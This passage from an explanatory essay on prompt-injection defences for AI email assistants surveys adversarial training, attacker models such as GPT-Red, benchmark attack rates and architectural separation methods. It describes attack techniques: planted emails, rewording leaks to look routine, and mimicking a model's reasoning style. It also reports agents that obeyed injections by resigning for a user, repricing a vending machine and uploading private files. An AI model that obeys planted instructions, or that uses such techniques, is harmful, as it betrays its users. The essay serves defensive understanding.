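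For an input *x* and an answer *y*, let *r*(*y*) = log[*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*)], where *π* is the model in training and *π*₀ is a frozen copy from before training. So *r*(*y*) measures how much more likely training has made that answer. Training minimises

−log *σ*(*β*[*r*(good) − *r*(bad)]),

where *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and *β* controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The loss shrinks as the gap between the two answers widens. Success rates fell below 10%, even for attacks much more sophisticated than those in training. The models were small open ones, which are now old.

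### Screening with a classifier

When a classifier flags incoming text as a likely injection, the software can block the text, remove part of it or warn the main model. The attacker has to fool both the classifier and the main model, but this adds protection only if the two don't fail on the same messages. EchoLeak and ReLeak got past both in Copilot.

False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a classifier catches 99% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless mail. Out of 10,000 emails, it would flag about 100 harmless ones along with the attack. Dana would soon stop reading the warnings, and if the software deleted flagged emails instead of warning her, she would lose real orders.

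Anthropic uses probes to inspect tool results before Claude acts on them. In some products it adds a second classifier that blocks Claude's dangerous tool calls, a combination it calls auto mode. How much these safeguards help varies a lot. For the browser version of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, the previous safeguards cut the success rate of Anthropic's own attacker only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones cut it to 1.4%.

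### Adversarial training and GPT-Red

Adversarial training uses successful attacks as training examples. The main difficulty is finding enough of them, because people who write attacks by hand are slow. OpenAI has automated the search. The process in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which concerns the agent in its Atlas browser, has these steps:

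1. An attacker model writes a planted email or web page with a particular harmful goal.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outsiders.
3. The attacker model revises the text and tries again, several times over, before it settles on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, strengthens the approaches that worked.
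5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that beat the old one.

One of these attacks was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a much larger version of this. GPT-Red is an attacker model trained by self-play, meaning it trained alongside the models it attacked. In each scenario it controls a piece of content, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and earns a reward if it causes a real failure. The defending models earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they gain nothing by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, attacks that used to work stop earning rewards, and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

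OpenAI spent about as much computing power on this as on some of its largest post-training runs, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. By the end, GPT-Red could beat nearly every model it faced, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to generate injections to train GPT-5.6. Weaker predecessors had already helped train each production model since GPT-5.3. The company keeps GPT-Red in-house so that attackers can't use it.

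GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of a public contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. It was also tested on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, practising on a simulation before attacking the real machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

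GPT-5.6 Sol, the model produced by this training, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test, it failed a sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. The success rate of one family of direct attacks fell from above 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10%. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary ability and no rise in needless refusals.

These numbers are weaker evidence about Dana's mail than they seem, because indirect injection is a different problem. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they came through tools and outside content. For indirect injection, OpenAI reports only a score above 97% on several of its own tests. The 0.05% figure measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training examples, so a different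 attacker might succeed more often.

### Results for newer models

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, in its models' system cards. For Claude Fable 5.1, it relied partly on a test that the security company Gray Swan developed from public contests, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. The test uses 1,804 of the contestants' attacks, chosen because they worked on many models, in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a computer's screen.

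| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards specific to injection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan | 1, 10, 15 | None | 0.1%, 0.7%, 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 1, 10, 15 | None | 0.4%, 3.6%, 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan | 15 | Any in Google's public service | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of developer tools and browsing | Not stated | Not stated | Under 3% |
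| Claude Fable 5.1 | Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | None | 2.64% of attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, stronger attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | None | 56.87% of attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, stronger attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Probes | 12.80% of attempts |

In the Gray Swan rows, the percentage is the chance that at least one of the attempts succeeds. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best model from another company, and most of the rest had rates between 24% and 53% at 15 attempts. The tool-use scenarios are probably the closest to reading email, and in those no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 15 attempts.

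Attack success rates from different tests are hard to compare. In July, Gray Swan's figure for Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The 4.8% figure for the same model comes from a later edition of the test, which had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

Fable 5.1's results also include answers from another model. A separate classifier sends requests it flags as possible hacking to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, including every one in which an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is impressive, but the requests the classifier left to Fable 5.1 may have contained weaker attacks.

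In the browser test, Anthropic wrote the attacks against the earlier Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models. No attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios. This is a good result, but with a sample of this size the true rate could still be as high as about 3% of scenarios, and nobody had redesigned the attacks to get past auto mode.

Companies have since released newer models, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). For Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that the model got worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in themselves. The pasted productivity article would therefore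 be more dangerous to Opus 5.5 than to Opus 5, but the supplier's email probably wouldn't be.

Cheap models also matter, because a company that uses a model to read every incoming message is unlikely to pay for the best model. Anthropic's budget model has improved too, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### Attackers who adapt

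An adaptive attack is one that the attacker redesigns with knowledge of the defence. Two of Anthropic's coding tests show how much this can matter. Both used the same 40 scenarios and allowed 200 attempts at each. An automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on earlier Claude models succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded against the same model in 90.93% of attempts. Anthropic calls this threat model highly permissive because the attacker practised on the test scenarios, which a real attacker normally couldn't do.

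In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. These included spotlighting, StruQ, a successor to SecAlign and several classifiers, and some were defences against jailbreaks. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, using optimisation based on the model's internals, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of these defences had reported success rates near zero when they were first published. The human attackers, more than 500 people in an online contest, beat all 12.

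That is strong evidence against trusting a defence tested only against fixed attacks. It is weaker evidence about current products, because the models were mostly small or are now old, and the attackers had far more access and feedback than the supplier would have.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran *LLMail-Inject*, a contest much closer to Dana's situation. Contestants sent emails to a simulated mail assistant. They won a level if an email got past the defence and made the model call the mail tool to send a specified text to a specified recipient. In some levels, the software had to retrieve the email first. The defences were spotlighting, a classifier, a second language model acting as judge, a detector that examined the assistant's internal activity, and all of these together. The assistants ran on Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, which are both from 2024 and now old.

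The contest drew 208,095 different attacks from 839 people, or about 248 each. Contestants could see which stage had stopped an email and adjust the next one. A stranger writing to Dana wouldn't get that feedback, but could practise on a copy of the same product.

In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim measured how much an attacker gains just by rewording the attack. They gave an assistant a fake secret, told it never to send the secret to any address except one, and asked it to summarise a web page that contained an attack. An attempt counted only if the assistant kept the secret when given a clean version of the page.

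GPT-4o resisted ten kinds of openly worded attack in all 200 trials. When the researchers reworded the attack so that leaking the secret looked like a routine technical part of the task, GPT-4o leaked it in 40% of trials overall and in every trial of the two most effective versions. Rewording sharply raised the leak rate in five of the six models tested. All six are old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral.

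Small changes in wording had large effects. Five paraphrases of one effective attack had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried two of them would have had an 82% chance of at least one success, and one who tried three would have had a 96% chance. Inventing a new attack was much harder than rewording an effective one. Thirteen new ideas failed in all 130 trials, although some worked when the researchers fitted them into a page that was already effective. Criminals therefore have reason to share or sell a working page.

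Several of the defences did badly in this experiment:

- A model with SecAlign training leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials. It had blocked a standard injection in all 20 trials, so the defence was working as designed and failed to carry over to the new kind of attack.
- Putting the page in a separate input role, without that training, gave 38.8%. An unprotected version of the same model gave 21.2%, but identical runs could differ by about 13 points, so the order of these three figures means little.
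- A prompt that listed forbidden uses of the secret and added that it must not leave "in any form" brought GPT-4o's rate from 31.9% to zero. When the researchers removed the catch-all phrase and kept the list, the rate was 48.8%.

A separate detector caught all 80 rewritten attacks and raised no false alarms, but its prompt described exactly what to look for. Rahman and Kim got attack success rates of zero without detecting the attacks, by restricting where data could go or by keeping the secret from the part of the system that read the page.

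They also tried some of the attacks on the ChatGPT product. All 48 attempts failed, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7.4%. They couldn't tell why the attacks failed, but the product may use a different model, a filter or a stricter prompt. Testing a model on its own can overstate the danger to people who use the finished product.

### What a success rate means for an inbox

In May 2026, the browser agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 gave way in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, as VentureBeat reported. Half a percent is a quarter of LivePI's lowest rate for email, but an attacker can make up for that with more attempts. If strangers send Dana's assistant 200 planted emails at that rate, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

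1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Independence is a strong assumption. An average of 0.5% could mean that every email has a 0.5% chance of working. It could also mean that the attack always works on one assistant in 200, because of how that assistant is set up, and never works on the others. In the second case, an attacker who sends Dana 200 emails still has only a 0.5% chance, because all 200 go to the same assistant.

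Real results lie somewhere between these extremes. This table compares some published rates with what independent attempts would have produced:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
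| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, which adds that safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%. Both models are now old. The formula is close for a few attempts but greatly overestimates the risk for many, presumably because some scenarios are far harder to attack than others. Fable 5.1's browser test shows this variation directly. Its 29 successful attacks came from only 10 of the 110 scenarios. If they had been spread at random, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one.

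The formula can also underestimate the risk because it leaves out what an attacker learns from failed attempts. The contestants in LLMail-Inject changed their emails after each failure, and an attacker who does that may have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

An attacker also doesn't have to want Dana's mail in particular. Anthropic points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If 10,000 assistants read it and each has on average a 0.5% chance of obeying, the expected number of victims is 50, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the assistants all run on the same model, the actual number could be far from 50, because the email may fail nearly everywhere or succeed against many people at once.

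### The case for raising the cost

OpenAI considers prompt injection, like online scams, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", even with training, and aims to keep making attacks more expensive. Most security works this way. Spam filters and fraud checks miss some spam and fraud, but they are still well worth having because they make many attacks unprofitable.

There is decent evidence that assistants are becoming harder to attack. GPT-5.6 resists attacks that nearly always worked on GPT-5.1, and Fable 5.1 did better than its predecessor even against the stronger coding attacker. Real attackers also work under worse conditions than testers. Anthropic notes that they usually don't know how their target's system is set up, and that each attempt makes detection more likely. A defender who catches one copy of an attack can train against it and protect every customer. If criminals already do well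 by deceiving people directly, as Proofpoint argues, even a moderate increase in difficulty may deter many of them from attacking assistants.

The argument is weaker when an attacker has one target valuable enough to justify practising on a copy of the product. It also depends on attacks staying hard to find. GPT-Red found far more of them than people did, and although OpenAI keeps it private, others can train their own attack models. Dana also can't recall her price emails once the supplier has read them, whereas a bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment.

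OpenAI advises Atlas users to supplement the model's own defenses by keeping the agent logged out of websites where the task doesn't need an account, and by checking what the agent is about to send before approving it.

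## Whether a model's architecture can enforce the separation

Training can make a model less likely to obey a sentence planted by a stranger, but it doesn't make it impossible. Some researchers have therefore tried to change how the model processes text, so that a planted sentence is less likely to act as an instruction. Engineers solved a similar problem in conventional software long ago.

Programmers prevent SQL injection on a website with parameterised queries, which send the database a command containing a placeholder and send the visitor's text separately. The database determines what the command does without using the text, so the text can only ever be a value. Similarly, with non-executable memory, the processor won't run anything stored in an area marked as data. In both cases the marking is kept outside the data, so nothing an attacker writes in the data can change it. *Trustworthy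 Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) calls this property "unforgeability by content" and argues that, without it, training can't guarantee that a model will keep instructions and data separate.

David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar cure. Developers who train a model to prefer some text, or mark the rest as data, are trying to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. SQL injection became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches, and he fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection.

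His argument is about current models. It leaves open whether someone could build a model that does make the distinction.

### How attention mixes the text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector called an embedding, so the word "send" has the same embedding in Dana's request as in the supplier's email. Many layers then update these vectors using the surrounding text. The updated vectors are called hidden states.

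The mixing happens in attention. At each position, the model gives every earlier token a weight and adds up what those tokens contribute. At the position where the assistant is about to write its next word, the sum has two parts:

Σ *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ (tokens from Dana and the developer) + Σ *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ (tokens from outsiders),

where *v*ⱼ is the contribution of token *j* and *α*ⱼ is its weight. The next layer receives only the total. A parameterised query keeps the two parts separate, but here both go into the same calculation, which eventually determines whether the assistant writes a summary or a tool call.

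### The inseparability argument

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, use this mixing to argue that perfect prevention is impossible. They define a property called Semantic-Faithful Control, which requires that if two pieces of outside text mean the same thing, the model is as likely to refuse a request, authorise a tool, route a task or write to memory with one as with the other. The meaning of the supplier's message may affect whether the assistant searches the mailbox, but encoding the same message oddly must not change the probability of a search.

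The first premise is that a model can't reliably recover where text came from once all of it shares one kind of representation. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error in telling them apart is

error = ½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sets of representations have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With a TV of 0.9, even an ideal judge would be wrong 5% of the time.

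The premise is clearly true for single embeddings, because between 62% and 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts, depending on the model, also appeared in ordinary users' messages. But a model also uses the neighbouring words and the role markers, and the paper simply assumes some overlap in the hidden states that combine all of these.

The supporting measurements are weak. Pant and colleagues compared hidden states for system prompts and user messages in Llama 3.1 8B, using a statistic that rose from 0.61 at the start to 0.91 and then fell to 0.76. Two sets of hidden states with no overlap could produce the same numbers. The paper also treats role markers as forgeable, but software can delete forged copies from outside text, as StruQ does. A reader of the whole sequence could then always tell who supplied each part, so the information isn't necessarily lost.

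The second premise is that untrusted tokens enter the computation that controls behaviour. This follows from the attention sum, since an assistant that gave the supplier's email no weight couldn't summarise it. The email can therefore affect the assistant's decisions, but the assistant won't necessarily obey it.

The third is that finite training can't cover every rewording. An attacker can translate, encode or pad a sentence in endless ways, and correct behaviour on the versions used in training doesn't logically guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. This assumes that nothing in the model's design forces it to treat all versions alike.

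Together the premises support only the conclusion that training on examples can't by itself guarantee that a model of this kind will always behave correctly. The proof takes an unseen rewording on which training hasn't guaranteed the right behaviour and concludes that the model gets it wrong, which doesn't follow. A pupil who has practised a hundred additions may get every later one right, even though the practice didn't guarantee it.

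Semantic-Faithful Control is also different from resistance to prompt injection. A model could satisfy the property perfectly while following every planted instruction, however it was worded. It could also violate the property without ever following one, if some meaningless characters slightly changed its chance of refusing a request. The paper's claim about injection therefore needs a further argument, which the paper doesn't provide.

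In a small test by Pant and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused all five injections. The injected text changed the length and tone of some answers, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't strictly violate the property they define. They also say they rule out only perfect prevention, and they recommend several layers of imperfect defences.

A model without a guarantee of separation might fail once in ten attempts or once in a billion. People rely on passwords, which a lucky guess could break, because guessing takes too long. A model that rarely fails could be relied on in the same way only if an attacker could do no better than guess. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that when separation is probabilistic, an attacker can use an optimiser to search for the exceptions. Security in practice therefore depends on how much work that search takes,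 which the theorem does not cover.

The argument doesn't apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, block attention between them, or leave decisions about tools to a program outside the model.

### How models judge who is speaking

Whether or not a model could recover the origin of text, it may not use that information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found a way to measure which role a model internally assigns to each token:

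1. They took passages of ordinary web text that contained no instructions.
2. They put each passage inside the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, the model's reasoning, its answer, and tool output.
3. They trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's hidden states.

Because the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then applied it to real conversations. They call the probability it assigns to the user role "Userness".

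In 200 conversations, they put text that users had written inside the markers for tool output, which is roughly the supplier's position in Dana's context. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in the four models tested, whereas it would have dropped to nearly zero if the markers determined the role. The probability of tool output never exceeded 20%. In one model, changing the marker lowered Userness only from 99.7% to 87.6%. The writing style, which still sounded like a user's, had much more effect than the marker.

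The markers also made little difference when the text was the model's own reasoning. In a conversation about gardening, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning when they had the right markers, 83% when they had no markers, and 85% when the markers attributed everything to the user.

An attacker can exploit this by imitating the style of a model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested this on agents that summarised a web page and had access to a private file. Ordinary injections made most of the models upload the file in 0–2% of attempts, but one did so in 26%. Adding imitation reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% for every model. In a related test with harmful questions, rewriting the imitation to keep its argument but not its style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

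For ordinary injections, the researchers kept the harmful request the same and varied what the surrounding text claimed about its author. They grouped 1,000 attempts by Userness, and the attack succeeded in 2% of the lowest group and 70% of the highest. The claims may have affected the model in other ways, so this doesn't prove that role confusion caused every success. But the pattern also held among texts that all claimed to come from the user, which makes role confusion a more convincing explanation.

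The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the researchers didn't measure the internal roles of larger models. In the models they studied, the markers were present, but the models gave more weight to cues that anyone can imitate. The results suggest that a clearer signal of origin might reduce the problem.

### Marking origin in the embeddings

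*ASIDE* encodes the difference between instructions and data in every token's embedding. The software labels each token as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embeddings of the data tokens by 90 degrees. It groups the numbers in each data token's embedding into pairs and turns each pair (*x*, *y*) into (−*y*, *x*). For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3).

The rotated vector is at a right angle to the original, so "send" in Dana's request and "send" in the supplier's email start out clearly different. Rotation preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between data tokens, so words with similar meanings remain similar. The method adds no parameters, and the attacker can't type a character that would undo the rotation.

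Developers can add the rotation to an existing model, but they have to train the model further to read rotated text. The researchers did this with six Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, none containing an attack. They trained the comparison models the same way, with special markers around the data and a prompt explaining the markers.

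Separation scores rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, and most models did ordinary tasks about as well as before. The average attack success rate across the models fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test of planted text and from 15.3% to 8.8% on another involving code. On two tests with stronger attacks, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%.

In the model with rotated embeddings, a simple classifier could tell instructions from data with 100% accuracy from the first layer. In ordinary models the classifier became reliable only after several layers, but the fact that it did casts some doubt on how much instructions and data overlap in the hidden states. To test whether the rotation itself was helping, the researchers gave the planted instructions normal embeddings and changed nothing else. The model then obeyed them almost twice as often.

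Pant and colleagues cite this design as an early example of the separation their theorem calls for. The design undermines their first premise, because origin is easy to read from the representations. But the data still goes through the same attention as everything else, and the model still learns what the rotation means from a finite number of examples. The success rate of 36% shows that even a perfectly readable label doesn't ensure that the model always respects the boundary.

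The tests also covered only single requests with no tools. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) added the rotation to GPT-OSS-20B, a newer OpenAI model that can use tools. The modified model completed only 10% of tasks on one set of agent tests and almost none on three others, because it mostly failed to produce usable tool calls. The paper promotes a rival method, but it reports trying several adaptations of *ASIDE* and choosing the best.

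### Changing attention itself

Shilov and colleagues label each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the markers, and use the labels inside attention. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head calculates its own weights. The method gives every head a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of untrusted tokens when a trusted token attends to them. Each head also has a gate for trusted tokens. The head then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

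Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to Dana's request and the supplier's sentence before gating, and its gates are 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text. The request then gets 1/1.1, or 91%, of the weight, and the sentence gets 9%. Training can greatly reduce the email's weight in heads that help the model follow instructions, while other heads still use it for the summary. Training changes only the gates, which for Llama 3.3 70B means 46,080 numbers, compared with the model's 70 billion parameters.

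The researchers trained an attacker model against each version and then tried every attacker on every version. These are the highest success rates on harmful goals that the attackers hadn't practised on:

| Model | No added defence | SecAlign training | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

Fixed attacks from the same test never succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, even without a defence, so the table is much more informative about a determined attacker. It doesn't cover the worst case, in which the attacker has a copy of the model's parameters. Such an attacker could still succeed on half of the test cases, but needed about three times as much computing as without the gates.

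The gates also reduced the share of tasks Llama completed on one set of agent tests from 33.7% to 18.3%, though it did about as well as before on the others. GPT-OSS-20B told the user about the injection in 3.1% of planted emails, down from 11.0%. Dana's assistant might safely ignore the supplier's sentence but never mention it, so she wouldn't know to be careful with that supplier.

Some attention heads had learned to attend more to untrusted text. With only those heads' gates active, the model flagged 28.2% of the planted emails. Resisting an attack and noticing it seem to depend on partly different mechanisms in the model.

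The full set of gates reduced the Userness of planted text and made the model better at recognising tool output. This fits Ye and colleagues' explanation and suggests that the gates do more than teach the model to recognise familiar attacks.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further and almost cut off the model's attention to untrusted text. Their design divides text into four "rings", for the operator, the model, the user and untrusted sources. It adds a learned vector to each token's embedding to mark its ring. It also adds a large negative number to the attention score whenever the user's or the model's tokens attend to untrusted ones. On three sets of attacks unlike those in training, success rates were 0.05% or lower for all four models tested. When the researchers switched off this attention penalty, the rates rose to between 12% and 98%, so the vectors alone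 gave little protection.

These numbers look almost perfect, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model suppresses legitimate text in the untrusted ring as fully as an injection. In the injection examples they used for training, they had put only the planted sentence in that ring and the rest of the document in the user's. An email program can't do this, because it can identify the supplier as the sender but not which sentence is an attack. If it put the whole message in the untrusted ring, the assistant would probably miss the question about the delivery date as well as the attack, and the defence would have no effect if it trusted the whole message.

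*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) describes a way to mark outside text that is meant to keep it readable to the model. Small added networks adjust the hidden states of the marked tokens at every layer except the first, while the original model stays unchanged. Penman trained the networks so that the mark means "do not execute instructions in this span", and compares it to the mark on non-executable memory.

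With every token of outside text marked, Qwen3.5-9B's separation score rose from 24.3% to 98.8%, although the training examples resembled that test. On agent tests unlike the training examples, the attack success rate fell from 12.8% to zero. The model could still quote all 500 test passages exactly, which matters for an assistant that has to copy order numbers from emails. A simpler adjustment in the same places worked nearly as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from changing the marked tokens throughout the model.

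An email can't add or remove such a mark, but Penman points out that it does influence the hidden states that the model's response to the mark depends on. When another model rewrote the injections to get past the defence, 10.8% succeeded, compared with 97% on the unprotected model. An attacker with the model's parameters succeeded on 72% of 50 test items, or 14% after the model had further training against such attacks. The processor in an ordinary computer applies a fixed rule to memory marked as data, whereas the model relies on a learned response to a mark that is just as hard to forge.

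### Whether a perfect origin signal would be enough

Suppose someone fixed even that, and Dana's assistant always knew who had written each token and never obeyed an outsider. Dana asks it to send a supplier whatever they need to ship an order on time. The supplier writes in an email that customs requires a copy of her current price agreement, and gives a new address for documents. The assistant sends the agreement there, following only Dana's instruction and knowing that the supplier wrote the email.

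As with the false account number on an invoice, the attacker supplied facts instead of instructions, and the assistant used them to fill in a tool call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives this as a reason separating instructions from data is unlikely to be enough.

Parameterised queries have a similar limit. They stop a visitor from rewriting a database command, but they will still store a thief's account number if the visitor enters one. With a parameterised query, though, the programmer has already chosen the command. Dana's assistant has to read the email to work out what to do next, so false data can change which action it takes.

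In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that the whole approach misses such attacks and also interferes with appropriate behaviour. They prefer to ask whether a flow of information suits its context, an idea from the privacy theory of contextual integrity. For example, it may be fine to send a price agreement to a colleague but not to a competitor. An attacker can misdescribe the flow, manipulate the rules that apply to it, or mix several flows together.

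This leads them to a second impossibility argument. An attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow looks legitimate, and a defender who tightens the rules to prevent this will also block some legitimate flows. The dilemma is most serious when the assistant relies on the attacker's account of the context. If the supplier claims to be a colleague, the assistant can check the staff directory, which the supplier can't edit. But Dana's firm probably has no record of what customs requires for this order, so the assistant would have to ask her, look elsewhere or take the supplier's word for it.

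Even the narrower job of ignoring outsiders' instructions depends on software that labels the text correctly. Shilov and colleagues say that their gates don't decide which sources to trust, and the other designs also take their labels from outside the model. OpenClaw put strangers' group-chat messages under the same role as its owner's requests. If the labels contained that mistake, any of these models would treat the strangers' messages as the owner's.

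## Provenance tagging: recording where each piece of text came from

A provenance label is a machine-readable record of where a piece of content came from, which the software stores outside the text, for example in a separate field attached to the message. When the mail tool returns the supplier's message, the software can record in the label which tool fetched it, when it arrived and its stated sender address. An ordinary assistant's software pastes the text into the context and makes no further use of that information.

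Spotlighting adds marks to a prompt for the model to read, but the model may not act on them. Software reads provenance labels and can refuse a tool call because of them, even if the model has fully obeyed the attacker's instructions. This works only if the attacker can't change the labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore counts the labels and the programs that copy and check them, but not the model, among the parts of a system that must work correctly for the rest to be safe.

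A label doesn't show that a text is true or harmless either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. A false note in an assistant's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Likewise, the invoice with the thief's account number did come from the supplier's mailbox, so a label naming that mailbox as the source is correct. The software can use the label only to apply rules, such as the ban on changing bank details by email.

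### What email authentication establishes

Anyone can type any address into the "From" line of an email, so a label that copies this line doesn't establish who sent it. To catch forgeries, mail servers use three standards that check the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign.

| Standard | What the receiving server checks | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| SPF (Sender Policy Framework) | Whether the delivering server is on a list that the domain's owner publishes | The domain in the return address, which readers rarely see, lets that server send its mail |
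| DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) | A digital signature, using a key that the signing domain publishes | The signing domain vouched for the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts since |
| DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) | Whether a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line | The domain that readers see is genuine |

DMARC also lets a domain's owner ask other servers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

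Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, suggest that an assistant could trust sender addresses that a mail server has authenticated under DMARC. Trusting the domain on this basis is reasonable, but DMARC doesn't identify the person who sent the message. The sending domain decides who may use the names in front of the @ sign, and the display name can be anything. A criminal can pass DMARC by registering a domain one letter away from a supplier's or by breaking into the supplier's real account.

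### Forwarded mail, quoted threads and shared documents

Authentication checks the delivery of a message as a whole, but the text inside may have several authors. If a colleague forwards the supplier's email to Dana, the forwarded copy is a new message from the colleague, so it passes every check even though the supplier wrote most of the text. Software that labelled the whole message "internal" because of its sender would mislabel the supplier's text.

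Automatic forwarding can cause the opposite error. The forwarding server usually isn't on the original domain's list, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature survives unless something changes the signed text, as a mailing list does when it adds a footer. A genuine message can then fail DMARC.

Quoted threads are worse, because the quoted part of a reply is ordinary text that the last sender can edit. If the supplier's reply quotes Dana's manager, the signature shows that the supplier's domain sent those words, but not that the manager wrote them. The fake invoices that Sublime Security found came with an invented chain of earlier replies. If the original is still in Dana's mailbox, software could compare the two versions. Otherwise, the cautious choice is to label the whole thread as coming from the least trusted person who could have written any of it.

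A shared document may keep an edit history, but that history attributes pasted text to whoever pasted it. In Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word, the hidden instructions ended up in a report that a trusted employee had produced. A browser loads each script on a page from an explicit address, usually over a secure connection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent has no comparable way to tell where an instruction came from.

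It is also hard to know who is allowed to read a text. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely.

### How labels combine

An assistant rarely passes on a text unchanged, so the software needs a rule for labelling what it makes out of several texts. Information-flow control, the branch of computer security that deals with this, puts the labels in order from less to more restrictive. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the two most common orderings:

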